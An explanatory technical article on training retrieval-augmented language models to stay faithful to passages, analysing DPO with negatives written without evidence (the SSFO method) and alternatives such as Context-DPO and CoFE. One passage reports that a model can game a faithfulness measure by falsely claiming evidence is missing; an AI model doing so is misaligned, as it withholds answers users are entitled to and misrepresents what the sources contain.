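# Training language models to stay faithful to evidence with negative answers written without it

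## Supported answers and training on pairs of answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its input as evidence. The answer is supposed to contain only what the passages support, but models often add information from their training. One remedy is to train the model further on pairs of answers to the same question, a supported one to prefer and an unsupported one to avoid. Writing the unsupported answers by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers take the passages away and let a model answer from the question alone. Whether such an answer is a good example of what to avoid depends on what "supported" means and on how the training uses the pair.

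### Why memory gets into the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$, given the question $x$, the passages $r$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already written, and picks the next token from this distribution. The distribution depends on both the passages and the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. The resulting text doesn't show which phrases were taken from a passage and which were recalled from training.

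In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) describe the result as interference, in which general patterns from the training data mix with the information in the input. This is clearest in a knowledge conflict, where the passages give one answer and the model's memory gives another. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions with passages altered to contradict well-known facts. Its answers matched the altered passages only 36% of the time. The usual training of chat models may contribute to the problem. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three collections of example instructions and found few examples whose answers depended on text supplied by the user. The paper argues that a model trained on such collections learns to give the user's text too little weight.

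### Faithfulness and truth

*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer $a$ to a question $q$ faithful to passages $P$ if $P$ supports the statement "the answer to $q$ is $a$", whether or not $a$ is true.

The running example comes from Li and colleagues. The question is "When was the first Apple iPhone made?" According to the passage, Apple announced the phone on January 9, 2007, Steve Jobs introduced it that day at the Macworld conference in San Francisco, and it went on sale in the United States on June 29, 2007. An answer can be true or false, and the passage can support it or not, which gives four combinations.

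| Case | Passage | Answer | Role in training for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | As above | The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007. | An answer to prefer |
| Supported and false | Altered to give June 29, 2008 | The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2008. | An answer to prefer, given this passage |
| Unsupported and true | As above | The first iPhone had a 3.5-inch screen. | An answer to avoid |
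| Unsupported and false | As above | The first iPhone went on sale in 2008. | An answer to avoid |

An answer can be supported by the retrieved passages and still be false. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such answers by having GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages with plausible errors in dates, people and places. A model that stays faithful to those passages repeats their errors.

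True but unsupported claims can be very common. In another experiment, Fadeeva and colleagues split the long answers of four small models into single claims and labelled each claim for truth and for support. Of the claims from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 91.0% were true and 62.6% were unsupported, so at least 53.6% must have been both. The prompt had asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so the figure does not measure how often models add unsupported claims without being asked to. Even so, a check for truth would miss most of the unsupported claims. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes the same thing happening unprompted in advice to students. For example, the references list documents A and B as requirements for studying in some country, and the answer adds a plausible C.

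Fadeeva and colleagues think that false claims matter more for fact-checking than true additions do, and that a correct statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages lack it. Their position suits a user who wants to know about the world much better than one who wants to know what is in a document. Duong and colleagues give the example of a patient record that lists pneumonia, treated with "antibiotics", and a summary that says the patient received amoxicillin. They class the summary as factual but unfaithful, since amoxicillin is a common prescription for pneumonia. Even calling it factual is generous, because the record doesn't show which drug this patient took. The summary presents a likely guess about patients in general as a fact about one of them, and its reader has no way to notice.

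A faithful answer can be no better than the passages it is based on. Li and colleagues warn that better faithfulness does not guarantee factual correctness. Training for faithfulness makes sense where someone else is responsible for the quality of the evidence.

### Three answers from memory

Suppose now that a model receives the iPhone question without the passage and writes three answers on three attempts.

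One attempt gives June 29, 2007. The model wrote this answer without seeing the passage, but the passage supports it, so labeling it unfaithful would be a mistake. Faithfulness depends on whether the text supports the answer, not on how the answer was produced. This is an accidentally supported negative, and it must not be used as an answer to avoid, because training would then push the model away from the date it should take from the passage. Such accidents are frequent wherever models know a lot. The part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that tests recall kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer without search, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro still answered 76.4% of them correctly.

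Another answer calls the phone "a revolutionary device" that combined a smartphone, a music player and a camera. None of this is in the passage, so the answer may serve as one to avoid, whether or not it is true. Li and colleagues took it from a model that did have the passage in its input, so it is a realistic example of the fault that training is meant to correct.

The last attempt gives 2008, which the passage contradicts, and it may also serve as a negative answer. Contradiction is worth distinguishing from lack of support, though, because a model could learn never to contradict a passage and still add unsupported remarks about revolutionary devices.

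### Partial support, common knowledge and "I don't know"

The definition is harder to apply to answers of more than a few words, because they can mix supported and unsupported claims. In the answer "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007. It was a revolutionary device," only the first sentence has support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for answers based on long documents, marks a whole response as inaccurate if a single informative claim in it lacks grounding. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools and documents, likewise labels a response with one ungrounded claim "ungrounded" rather than "partially grounded". This strictness is reasonable for evaluating an answer but crude for training, since a label on the whole answer penalizes the good sentence together with the bad one. The natural fix is to judge individual sentences or claims.

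Smaller units do not remove the difficulty entirely. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model was asked about harvesting chestnuts and claimed that the *best* time was the period of 10 to 30 days in which, according to a passage, most nuts ripen. The passage only partly supports this claim, and a support checker (a separate model that scores how far a text supports a statement) gave it 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 40% of the claims they scored fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Two human annotators who judged the same 100 claims for faithfulness agreed on 78.

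The definition also has to state how much common knowledge the reader may use, because no sentence follows from a passage unless the reader already knows something. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) define this limit using logic in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Let $D$ be the document, $s$ a sentence of the answer, and $E$ the body of outside knowledge about the world, which excludes knowledge of the language itself.

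- If $D$ implies $s$, the document supports the sentence. The support is explicit if everything in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$, and implicit otherwise.
- If $D$ implies that $s$ is false, the sentence contradicts the document.
- If $D$ alone does not imply $s$ but $D$ and $E$ together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent".
- If $D$ neither implies nor contradicts $s$, and even $D$ and $E$ together do not imply it, the sentence is fabricated.

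Ding and colleagues give the example of a news article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wins his sixth green jacket, and a summary stating that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, but it looks unsupported to someone who doesn't know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket. Two annotators labeled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, and on average about 9% of a model's sentences were Out-Dependent, meaning that a reader needs knowledge from outside the article to verify them. Even strong 2025 models such as GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of sentences.

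On the iPhone passage, "Apple released the phone less than six months after announcing it" has implicit support, since the two dates imply it. "Apple released it before the first Android phone" is Out-Dependent, and so is the remark about the 3.5-inch screen. The category seems too wide for training. The green jacket summary uses outside knowledge to interpret the document, while the screen remark adds a new fact, but both lack support under the strict definition. The screen remark is a reasonable negative answer. The green jacket summary is a poor one because people wrote the model's reference answers using ordinary common sense, so those answers will contain similar interpretations, and training would reward in one pair what it punishes in the next. Ding and colleagues also assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other, so the category gives no guidance in a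 knowledge conflict, where they do.

The bare answer "I don't know" makes no claim about iPhones that a passage could support or fail to support, and benchmarks handle it differently. Filice and colleagues treat it as abstention and do not count it among the faithful answers. *GroUSE* (2024), a test for automatic graders, records faithfulness as not measurable when an answer consists only of a statement that no document responds to the question. The rule in *VAKRA* seems the most useful for training. It treats a claim that the question cannot be answered as grounded if and only if the document lacks the information. "The passage does not give a date" is therefore false of the iPhone passage, but would be true and supported for a passage on the iPhone's camera.

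A model can also game a faithfulness measure by refusing to answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of models on company documents, notes that a response can be faithful yet incorrect if it claims that evidence is missing when the question was answerable. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* disqualifies responses that are fully grounded but too evasive to meet the user's request. In training pairs, "I don't know" is therefore a fitting preferred answer when the passages lack the information. Using it as the rejected answer teaches the model to attempt an answer, which may be desirable but has little to do with whether the answer is supported.

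### Positives, negatives and the DPO loss

A training pair, then, consists of a positive, which training should make more likely, and a negative, which it should make less likely, both for the same question and passages. The most familiar way of training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for preferences that people express between two answers. Duong and colleagues apply it to supported and unsupported text. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

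$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].
$$

Here $x$ is the input (the question and the passages), $y^+$ is the positive answer, and $y^-$ is the negative answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of training pairs $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference, and "log" is the natural logarithm.

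The formula comes from a short argument. Suppose each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and suppose the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, a standard assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Among models that seek high reward but pay a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for departing from the reference, the best one satisfies

$$
r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),
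$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the input alone. It is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts, and what remains is the expression inside the loss. With pairs made by withholding the passages there is no judge. The label comes from the way the answers were produced, and it is only as good as the assumption that an answer written without evidence lacks support.

A small calculation makes this concrete. Let the positive be the release date and the negative the remark about a revolutionary device, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Say the reference model gives the positive a log-probability of −12 and the negative −10, so that it finds the unsupported remark about seven times as likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). At the start the model in training equals its reference, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. After some training the positive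 stands at −11 and the negative at −14. Then

$$
0.1\times\big[(-11+12) - (-14+10)\big] = 0.1 \times [1 + 4] = 0.5, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474.
$$

The loss has fallen, and the supported answer is now about twenty times as likely as the unsupported one. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the positive had dropped to −13 and the negative to −16, the bracket would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474, although the supported answer would have become less likely than before.

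Rafailov and colleagues also show that the gradient update for each pair raises the log-probability of the positive and lowers that of the negative, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the number just computed (0 at the start, 0.5 later). The weight is largest where the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. This is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model hasn't yet learned, but it causes a problem when the passages happen to support a negative. As the model learns from the other pairs to follow the passages, the "negative" that gives June 29, 2007 tends to become more likely. $m$ for that pair can then turn negative, which gives the wrong label more weight than most of the correct ones.

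### Why good answers alone are not enough

The obvious alternative is to drop the negatives and fine-tune the model only on supported answers, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$. Unsupported answers do lose some probability, because probabilities must sum to one. But at each step, training pushes down the other candidate tokens according to how probable they were, regardless of whether the evidence supports them. A faithful paraphrase of the release date loses probability in the same way as an invented date, because the loss has no term that distinguishes them.

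Another weakness is that a model that has already learned the date can reach a low loss on the positive answer without using the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on many answers it has already learned makes it rely more on memory.

Li and colleagues trained one Llama model to reproduce reference answers, and another on the same answers with an added objective that ranks each reference sentence above a negative. This objective is related to DPO but doesn't use a frozen reference model. A support checker gave the second model's answers a higher average score than the first's, 71.7 out of 100 compared with 65.3 on questions like those in training, and 64.7 compared with 44.9 on questions with altered passages. The second model was also trained sentence by sentence, so the negatives may not account for all of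 the gain. But the gain is largest where the passages disagree with the model's memory, which is where one would expect negatives to help.

### What a good negative must be like

The negative answer must be unsupported by the passages. Withholding the passages while the model writes does not guarantee this, because the model may still write an answer that they support.

The negative must also be close enough to the positive to teach the model something. Duong and colleagues ask for negatives that are as fluent as the model's own output and largely consistent with the input, but contain some spans of text that the input does not support. They say that text written without seeing the input is too easy to tell apart. Training on such text can lower the DPO loss without usefully changing the model. If the reference model gives a negative about an unrelated subject a log-probability of −80, and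 training lowers it to −90 while the positive's log-probability stays the same, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$. This loss is lower than that of the iPhone pair above, but nothing of practical importance has changed, because the model was never going to write that negative answer.

Finally, the negative should differ from the positive only in whether the evidence supports it, and even a plausible negative can fail this requirement. The loss rewards the model for raising the positive's probability relative to the negative's, regardless of why the positive is better. If the negatives are usually longer or chattier, the model can learn to prefer shorter or less chatty answers instead of supported ones.

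The answers from memory meet these standards unevenly. "June 29, 2007" is fluent, likely and similar to the positive answer, but it is useless as a negative because the passage supports it. "2008" differs from the positive in almost nothing but support, but a model that has learned the right date would seldom write it, so there is little to unlearn. Models do write the answer about a "revolutionary device", but its promotional tone also distinguishes it from a plain statement of dates.

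A better pair would have "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, in the United States" as the positive and "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, with a 3.5-inch screen" as the negative. The negative is true, natural and about as long as the positive, but the passage does not support it. The answers also begin with the same words. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, so the shared tokens add the same amount to both answers and cancel in the DPO loss. Training then acts only on the words after the date, where the negative departs from the passage.

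## Writing negative answers from the question alone

Withholding the passages requires generating only one extra answer per question. *SSFO* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete training method on this idea, and the method does well in the paper's own tests. The argument for the method is weaker than the results, because one of its premises is often false.

### The argument for withholding the passages

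A model that sees only the question must answer from memory or by guessing. *OKBench* (2025) consists of questions about recent news, which a model can hardly have memorized. Without the news article, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba) still got 41.7% of them right, and the 72-billion-parameter version got 56.3%. The smallest models in the test scored between 26% and 29%, which suggests that they were choosing among four options, and the larger ones presumably guessed well. A lucky guess, like a correct memory, produces an answer that was meant as a negative but that the evidence happens to support.

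The argument also depends on answers from memory resembling the errors a model makes when it does have the passages. The evidence partly supports this. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, sorted 50 unfaithful answers that a small Llama 2 model had written with the passages in its input. The most common kind was partly faithful, with the gaps filled from memory, and the next most common was entirely invented. They also found that two Llama 2 models of different sizes each learned more from their own faulty answers than from the other's, which is a reason to let the model in training write its own negatives. But an answer written without any passages comes entirely from memory, so it resembles the wholly invented answers more than the more common mixed ones.

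Models also tend to drop a wrong answer from memory once they read the passage. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, first asked several models questions without a passage. They kept the questions where the answer was wrong and conflicted with the passage, and asked them again with the passage. In one example, a model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the passage it was cholera. The three models in the main comparison repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. "Malaria" would therefore be correctly labeled as a negative but of little use, since the model would probably drop it anyway. However, the researchers asked for very short answers, so the experiment could not show whether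 models add unsupported remarks to a correct answer.

Finally, the method assumes that the passages don't contain what the model writes from memory. This assumption fails whenever the model's memory agrees with the passages, which is likely because training texts and retrieved passages describe the same world and are sometimes the same Wikipedia article.

### How often memory and passages agree

In the first step of their experiment, Kortukov and colleagues measure how often models answer correctly without the passage, using six sets of questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of their models.

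| Question set | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 39% | 43% |
| SQuAD | 31% | 39% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 57% | 66% |
| TriviaQA | 66% | 82% | 89% |
| SearchQA | 73% | 86% | 90% |

In these sets the passage contains the reference answer, so it normally supports a correct answer from memory. It also supports some answers that are counted as wrong, for example because they are too broad to match the reference. Kortukov and colleagues used a support checker to find and remove these. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the checker found 319 such answers in addition to the 8,520 correct ones, which leaves only 31% of all answers in conflict with the passage. Using all the answers as negatives would therefore mislabel more than two thirds of them.

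These models date from 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the recall questions of *The FACTS Leaderboard* suggests that newer ones remember more. Recall also increases with size among much smaller models. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model with 135 million parameters answered 11.2% of SQuAD questions without the passage, and one with 3 billion answered 39.7%. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same trend on SQuAD and Natural Questions.

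Average accuracy understates the problem, because models remember the facts that a text mentions better than those it omits. *CLADE* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B about the diseases associated with various drugs, without showing it the drugs' Wikipedia articles. The model was right on 65.7% of the facts that the articles mention and 32.0% of those they don't. For diseases that a drug is used to treat, the figures were 84.2% and 44.0%. This is probably because well-known facts appear in both the articles and the training data. Researchers usually build training pairs from questions whose passages contain the answer, so they select the facts that a model remembers most reliably.

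Whether a model can answer correctly without the passages depends at least as much on the subject as on the model. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed the retrieved text from a question-answering system. The model could still produce most of the system's correct answers on KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, but almost none on LOONG's questions about company finances. Withholding the passages is therefore a much safer way to produce negatives for company accounts or internal documents than for general knowledge.

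Some questions are ambiguous without their passage. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) had two annotators check 100 SQuAD questions, and they judged that 69 had a unique answer without the passage. Kortukov and colleagues quote a question like the other 31, "Who was the main performer at this year's halftime show?" The passage is about Super Bowl 50, where Coldplay headlined, but the question doesn't say which year it means, and the model answered Beyoncé from memory. Her name is a useful negative because the passage mentions her as a guest. Their smaller Llama 2 model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to stick to a wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the passage. But an ambiguous question can just as easily produce an answer about an unrelated show, which is too far from the passage to teach the model much.

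### The SSFO recipe

SSFO stands for self-supervised faithfulness optimization. "Self-supervised" means the training signal comes from the model's own answers, without labels from people or a stronger model. The procedure has five steps.

1. Tang and colleagues draw 900 pairs of a question and a passage at random from MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of search questions and web passages.
2. The model receives the passage and the question and writes the positive. The prompt ends with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it is not sure.
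3. The same model receives the question alone, with the same closing instruction, and writes the negative.
4. Tang and colleagues discard the pairs in which the negative is "I don't know".
5. They train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs, with both the question and the passage in the input.

In the notation of the DPO loss, with $q$ for the question and $P$ for the passage,

$$
y^+ \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q, P), \qquad y^- \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q), \qquad x = (q, P),
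$$

where "$\sim$" means that the answer is a random draw from the model's distribution. The model writes the negative without the passage, but training lowers the probability of that answer in the presence of the passage. The loss never directly asks the model to change what it says when it has no evidence.

After the fourth step there were 966 pairs for Llama-3-8B, 643 for Qwen2.5-7B and 842 for Mistral-7B. The fourth step only discards pairs, so the Llama count should not exceed the 900 pairs before it, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the figure of 900 is right for the other two models, Qwen declined to answer 29% of the questions and Mistral 6%.

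None of the steps tests whether the passage supports either answer. The positive answer can include remarks from the model's memory, so Tang and colleagues call their labels "silver", where others assume golden ones. The negative answer can be entirely correct, and because they don't report how many MS MARCO questions their models answer correctly without the passage, readers can't tell from the paper how many negatives are mislabeled.

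Removing the "I don't know" replies is sensible, but it may increase the share of negatives that the passage happens to support. A model allowed to decline when unsure will tend to answer the questions it can answer correctly, and those answers are likely to agree with the passage. *From Crawled to Published* notes that models can also hold information they won't assert. If the prompt didn't invite the model to decline, SSFO would get more wrong guesses, which are more reliably unsupported but perhaps less typical of what the model would write by itself.

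### Results on altered and ordinary passages

Tang and colleagues tested the trained models on several sets of questions. NQ-Swap is a version of Natural Questions with names in the passages exchanged, so that the evidence contradicts what a model is likely to remember. In MemoTrap, the model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, such as completing "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" instead of "yourself". SQuAD has ordinary questions about short, unaltered passages. The main competing method, from *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also uses DPO but trains on deliberately altered passages.

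| Model | Test | Before training | Context-DPO | SSFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 73.5% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| | MemoTrap | 73.6% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| | SQuAD | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap | 79.4% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| | MemoTrap | 54.2% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| | SQuAD | 90.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 67.8% | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| | MemoTrap | 34.3% | 33.2% | 37.2% |
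| | SQuAD | 84.8% | 86.5% | 89.0% |

SSFO improves on the original model in every row. It also beats Context-DPO in seven of the nine, using roughly 800 training pairs against 5,000. The two exceptions are both with Llama, on NQ-Swap and SQuAD. NQ-Swap should favor Context-DPO because the passages it trains on also have their names exchanged, so SSFO's lead there on the other two models is impressive. A variant with a heavier penalty on the negative scores higher than SSFO in most comparisons, which Tang and colleagues explain by where the lost probability goes.

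Although the training pairs were in English, Llama's score on Chinese questions also rose, from 78.8% to 84.9%. Its score on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose from 2.54 to 2.70, so training did not obviously damage its general usefulness.

The scoring is generous, however, because an output counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches a reference answer. An answer with the right date and three invented remarks gets full marks. Copying from the passage also helps the score. When asked what people often call cultural imperialism, the trained Llama reproduced a long stretch of the passage almost word for word, which is faithful but hardly answers the question. For long answers, Tang and colleagues report only word overlap with a reference text. Their tests are good evidence that SSFO makes models use the passage more, but only weak evidence that it makes them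 add less to it.

They also trained five sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | NQ-Swap, before and after | MemoTrap, before and after | SQuAD, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 65.8% → 79.7% | 25.4% → 41.1% | 88.8% → 92.9% |
| 3 billion | 76.4% → 82.1% | 47.7% → 59.1% | 88.2% → 92.4% |
| 7 billion | 79.4% → 84.2% | 54.2% → 57.7% | 90.3% → 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 82.2% → 85.0% | 64.1% → 66.5% | 90.0% → 92.8% |
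| 72 billion | 79.8% → 82.5% | 67.0% → 67.4% | 91.2% → 91.7% |

The smallest model gains 13.9 points on NQ-Swap (the paper's text mistakenly credits this figure to MemoTrap), and the largest gains 2.7. The gains shrink partly because better models have less room to improve. But on NQ-Swap the 72-billion-parameter model starts at almost the same score as the 7-billion-parameter model and gains about half as much. That would fit the idea that a larger model, which has memorized more, writes more negatives that the passages support. The evidence is thin, since large models differ from small ones in many other ways, and Tang and colleagues did not check the negatives.

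In a last experiment, they trained on increasing fractions of the pairs, in steps of 10%. Training on 50% to 60% of the pairs, about 400 to 500, gave 85% of the full gain. They suspect that training is so efficient because both answers in a pair are in the model's own style, so the main difference left to learn is whether the evidence supports the answer.

### Why unfiltered negatives can still work

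If many negatives have the wrong label, one explanation for the results is that most of the wrong labels do little harm. Suppose the model answers "June 29, 2007" both with the passage and without it. The two answers are identical, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel, and the pair contributes a constant $\log 2$ to the loss and nothing to the gradient. If one answer is a paraphrase of the other, much of the effect on the date cancels and training acts mainly on the difference in wording. Both kinds of pair waste computation, and the paraphrases may also teach the model an irrelevant preference for one phrasing.

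The harmful case is a supported negative paired with a bad positive, because the label then prefers the worse answer. The model may misread the passage and give the date of the announcement, January 9, as the date of sale, but give the right date from memory. Or it may reply "I don't know" with the passage and answer correctly without it. The SSFO rule as described discards a pair only when the *negative* is an abstention, so it keeps this pair.

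A rough calculation shows how much of this the method can bear. At the start of training all pairs have equal weight in the gradient. Let $g$ be the average push from a correctly labeled pair, $a$ the share of pairs whose two answers agree and cancel, and $b$ the share with a reversed label. If the reversed pairs are otherwise like the correct ones, the average push over all pairs is

$$
(1-a-b)\,g + a\cdot 0 + b\,(-g) = (1-a-2b)\,g .
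$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.05$ this is $0.5\,g$, so training still moves in the right direction, at half strength. The direction reverses only if $a + 2b$ exceeds 1. The balance gets worse later in training, since DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's ranking differs from the label. SSFO stops early enough to limit this, since one pass through the data takes only about 80 to 120 updates of 8 pairs each, at a low learning rate.

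Older work on summarization gives some direct evidence that noisy negatives can be useful. *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents* (Wang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoFE, which replaces the evidence with an invented document. One model expands a reference summary into a fake news article, which requires making up details, and another summarizes the fake article to produce the negative. In one example, the real article reports that Zimbabwe's president and the opposition leader will sign a deal. In the fake article they reached it on Thursday, and the resulting negative reports that they "reached deal to end crisis".

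Human judges found that the real documents nevertheless supported 19% to 34% of these negatives, depending on the dataset. The figure was 39% to 60% for CLIFF, an earlier method that uses a summarizer's low-probability outputs as negatives. The gap was widest on XSum, a set of BBC articles, with 19% for CoFE and 60% for CLIFF. Yet both methods raised the share of faithful summaries on XSum from 64% to 68%.

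With 100 summaries per method, a rise of four points could easily be chance, and the two methods also train differently. Wang and colleagues therefore ran CoFE's training on CLIFF's negatives. An automatic faithfulness score fell on all three datasets, but by no more than 0.31 points on a scale of 100, so cleaner negatives seem to help a little. CoFE's training also tolerates mislabeled negatives better than DPO does. It teaches the model to write faithful summaries after one marker and unfaithful ones after another, and only the first marker is used after training. A faithful summary mislabeled as a negative mostly affects what the model writes after the second marker, whereas DPO directly lowers that summary's probability.

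Tang and colleagues' results show that SSFO brings some improvement without filtering out negative answers that the evidence happens to support. But they did not compare SSFO with a filtered version, so their results don't measure how much those answers reduce the improvement.

### Other sources of negatives

Withholding the passages is one of several ways to make a negative answer. The table applies five others to the iPhone passage, in which the phone went on sale on June 29, 2007.

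| Source | Possible negative | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the passage | It came out in 2007 and was a revolutionary device. | The model writes in its own style and from its own memory | One more answer per question; the passage may support the result |
| Swapping a name or date in a correct answer | It went on sale on June 29, 2009. | Length and wording stay almost the same, and support disappears | A capable model to make the edits; errors unlike real ones |
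| Altering the passage to give 2008 | It went on sale on June 29, 2007. | The passage contradicts the negative by construction | A database of facts and a strong model to write passages; implausible evidence |
| Requesting an unfaithful answer | Apple delayed the launch by six months. | The model sees the passage and can depart from it | Errors made to order, with no guarantee that they lack support |
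| Summarizing an invented document | Apple released the phone after a dispute with suppliers. | Both answers read like text written from a document | Extra models to train; some negatives still have support |

Context-DPO avoids accidental support by changing the evidence instead of the answer. Bi and colleagues take facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, so that models are sure to remember them. GPT-4 writes a passage around each fact, and the researchers then replace the key name. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American and Željko Komšić becomes president of the United States. When the question is who leads the country where Moore holds citizenship, the positive answer ends with Komšić and the negative with Charles III. Both answers use template sentences, so they hardly differ in form.

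A model's strong memory makes SSFO's negatives worse but Context-DPO's more realistic. On the simplest of Bi and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o gave the true answer 56.7% of the time and the answer from the altered passage 12.1%, so models do write "stubborn" answers like the ones Context-DPO uses as negatives. Training Qwen2-7B on pairs of faithful and stubborn answers raised the share of its answers that follow the passage from 24.0% to 74.3%. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone raised it only to 24.8%, but such a small gain may mean that this baseline had too little training.

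The method's weakness is the kind of conflict it teaches. The passages are often absurd, and Kortukov and colleagues found that models seldom repeat a wrong memorized answer when a real document corrects it. Every negative also contradicts its passage, so the pairs never penalize a true but unsupported addition such as the iPhone's 3.5-inch screen. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested the method in ordinary retrieval settings, though the SQuAD results above suggest that it carries over modestly to ordinary passages. More recently, researchers have also looked for gains in the choice of pairs. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss and changes only which pairs enter it and in what proportion, so any gain must come from the pairs.

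Huang and colleagues compared several sources of negative answers using one training method, which resembles CoFE's. In one source, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model swapped names or relations in faithful answers. These negatives brought only marginal improvement, even though they match the positives most closely. In another, the model being trained received the question, the passages and a faithful answer, and was asked to write an unfaithful one. It mostly invented things from memory, much as a model without passages does, and training on these negatives gave better results than training on the swaps.

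The best negatives came from a third source, a model in which Huang and colleagues switched off 100 "retrieval heads", components that copy information from the input. The passages stay in place, but the model can make little use of them. This cut the average faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 80.1 to 35.9, while switching off 100 other heads at random cut it only to 77.1. The resulting errors fell into much the same categories as the model's natural ones. Another Llama 2 model of that size averaged 80.0 when trained with these negatives, compared with 73.0 when trained on faithful answers alone. Switching off 50 heads gave less useful negatives. So did switching off 150, which Huang and colleagues attribute to incoherent text. A negative can therefore be too good or too bad to be useful, and closeness in wording alone is not enough to tell which.

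A weaker model's answers are another easy but risky source of negatives. Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, trained a scoring model on pairs in which a stronger model wrote the positive and a weaker one the negative, both with access to the document. They added these pairs to existing human-labeled data and used the resulting scores to train Mistral-7B. GPT-4, as judge, preferred its answers by 62% to 23% over those of a Mistral trained with scores from the human-labeled data alone. But the added pairs lowered the scoring model's result on a benchmark for detecting unfaithful text from 83.1 to 80.7. Naseem and colleagues conclude that the pairs probably taught general quality more than faithfulness. They also tried very random samples from a model as negatives, keeping only those that automatic support checkers scored below a threshold. These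 pairs slightly improved the detection of unfaithful text, to 83.6, but improved the answers judged by GPT-4 much less than the weaker model's pairs had.

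## Filtering by how much the passages raise an answer's probability

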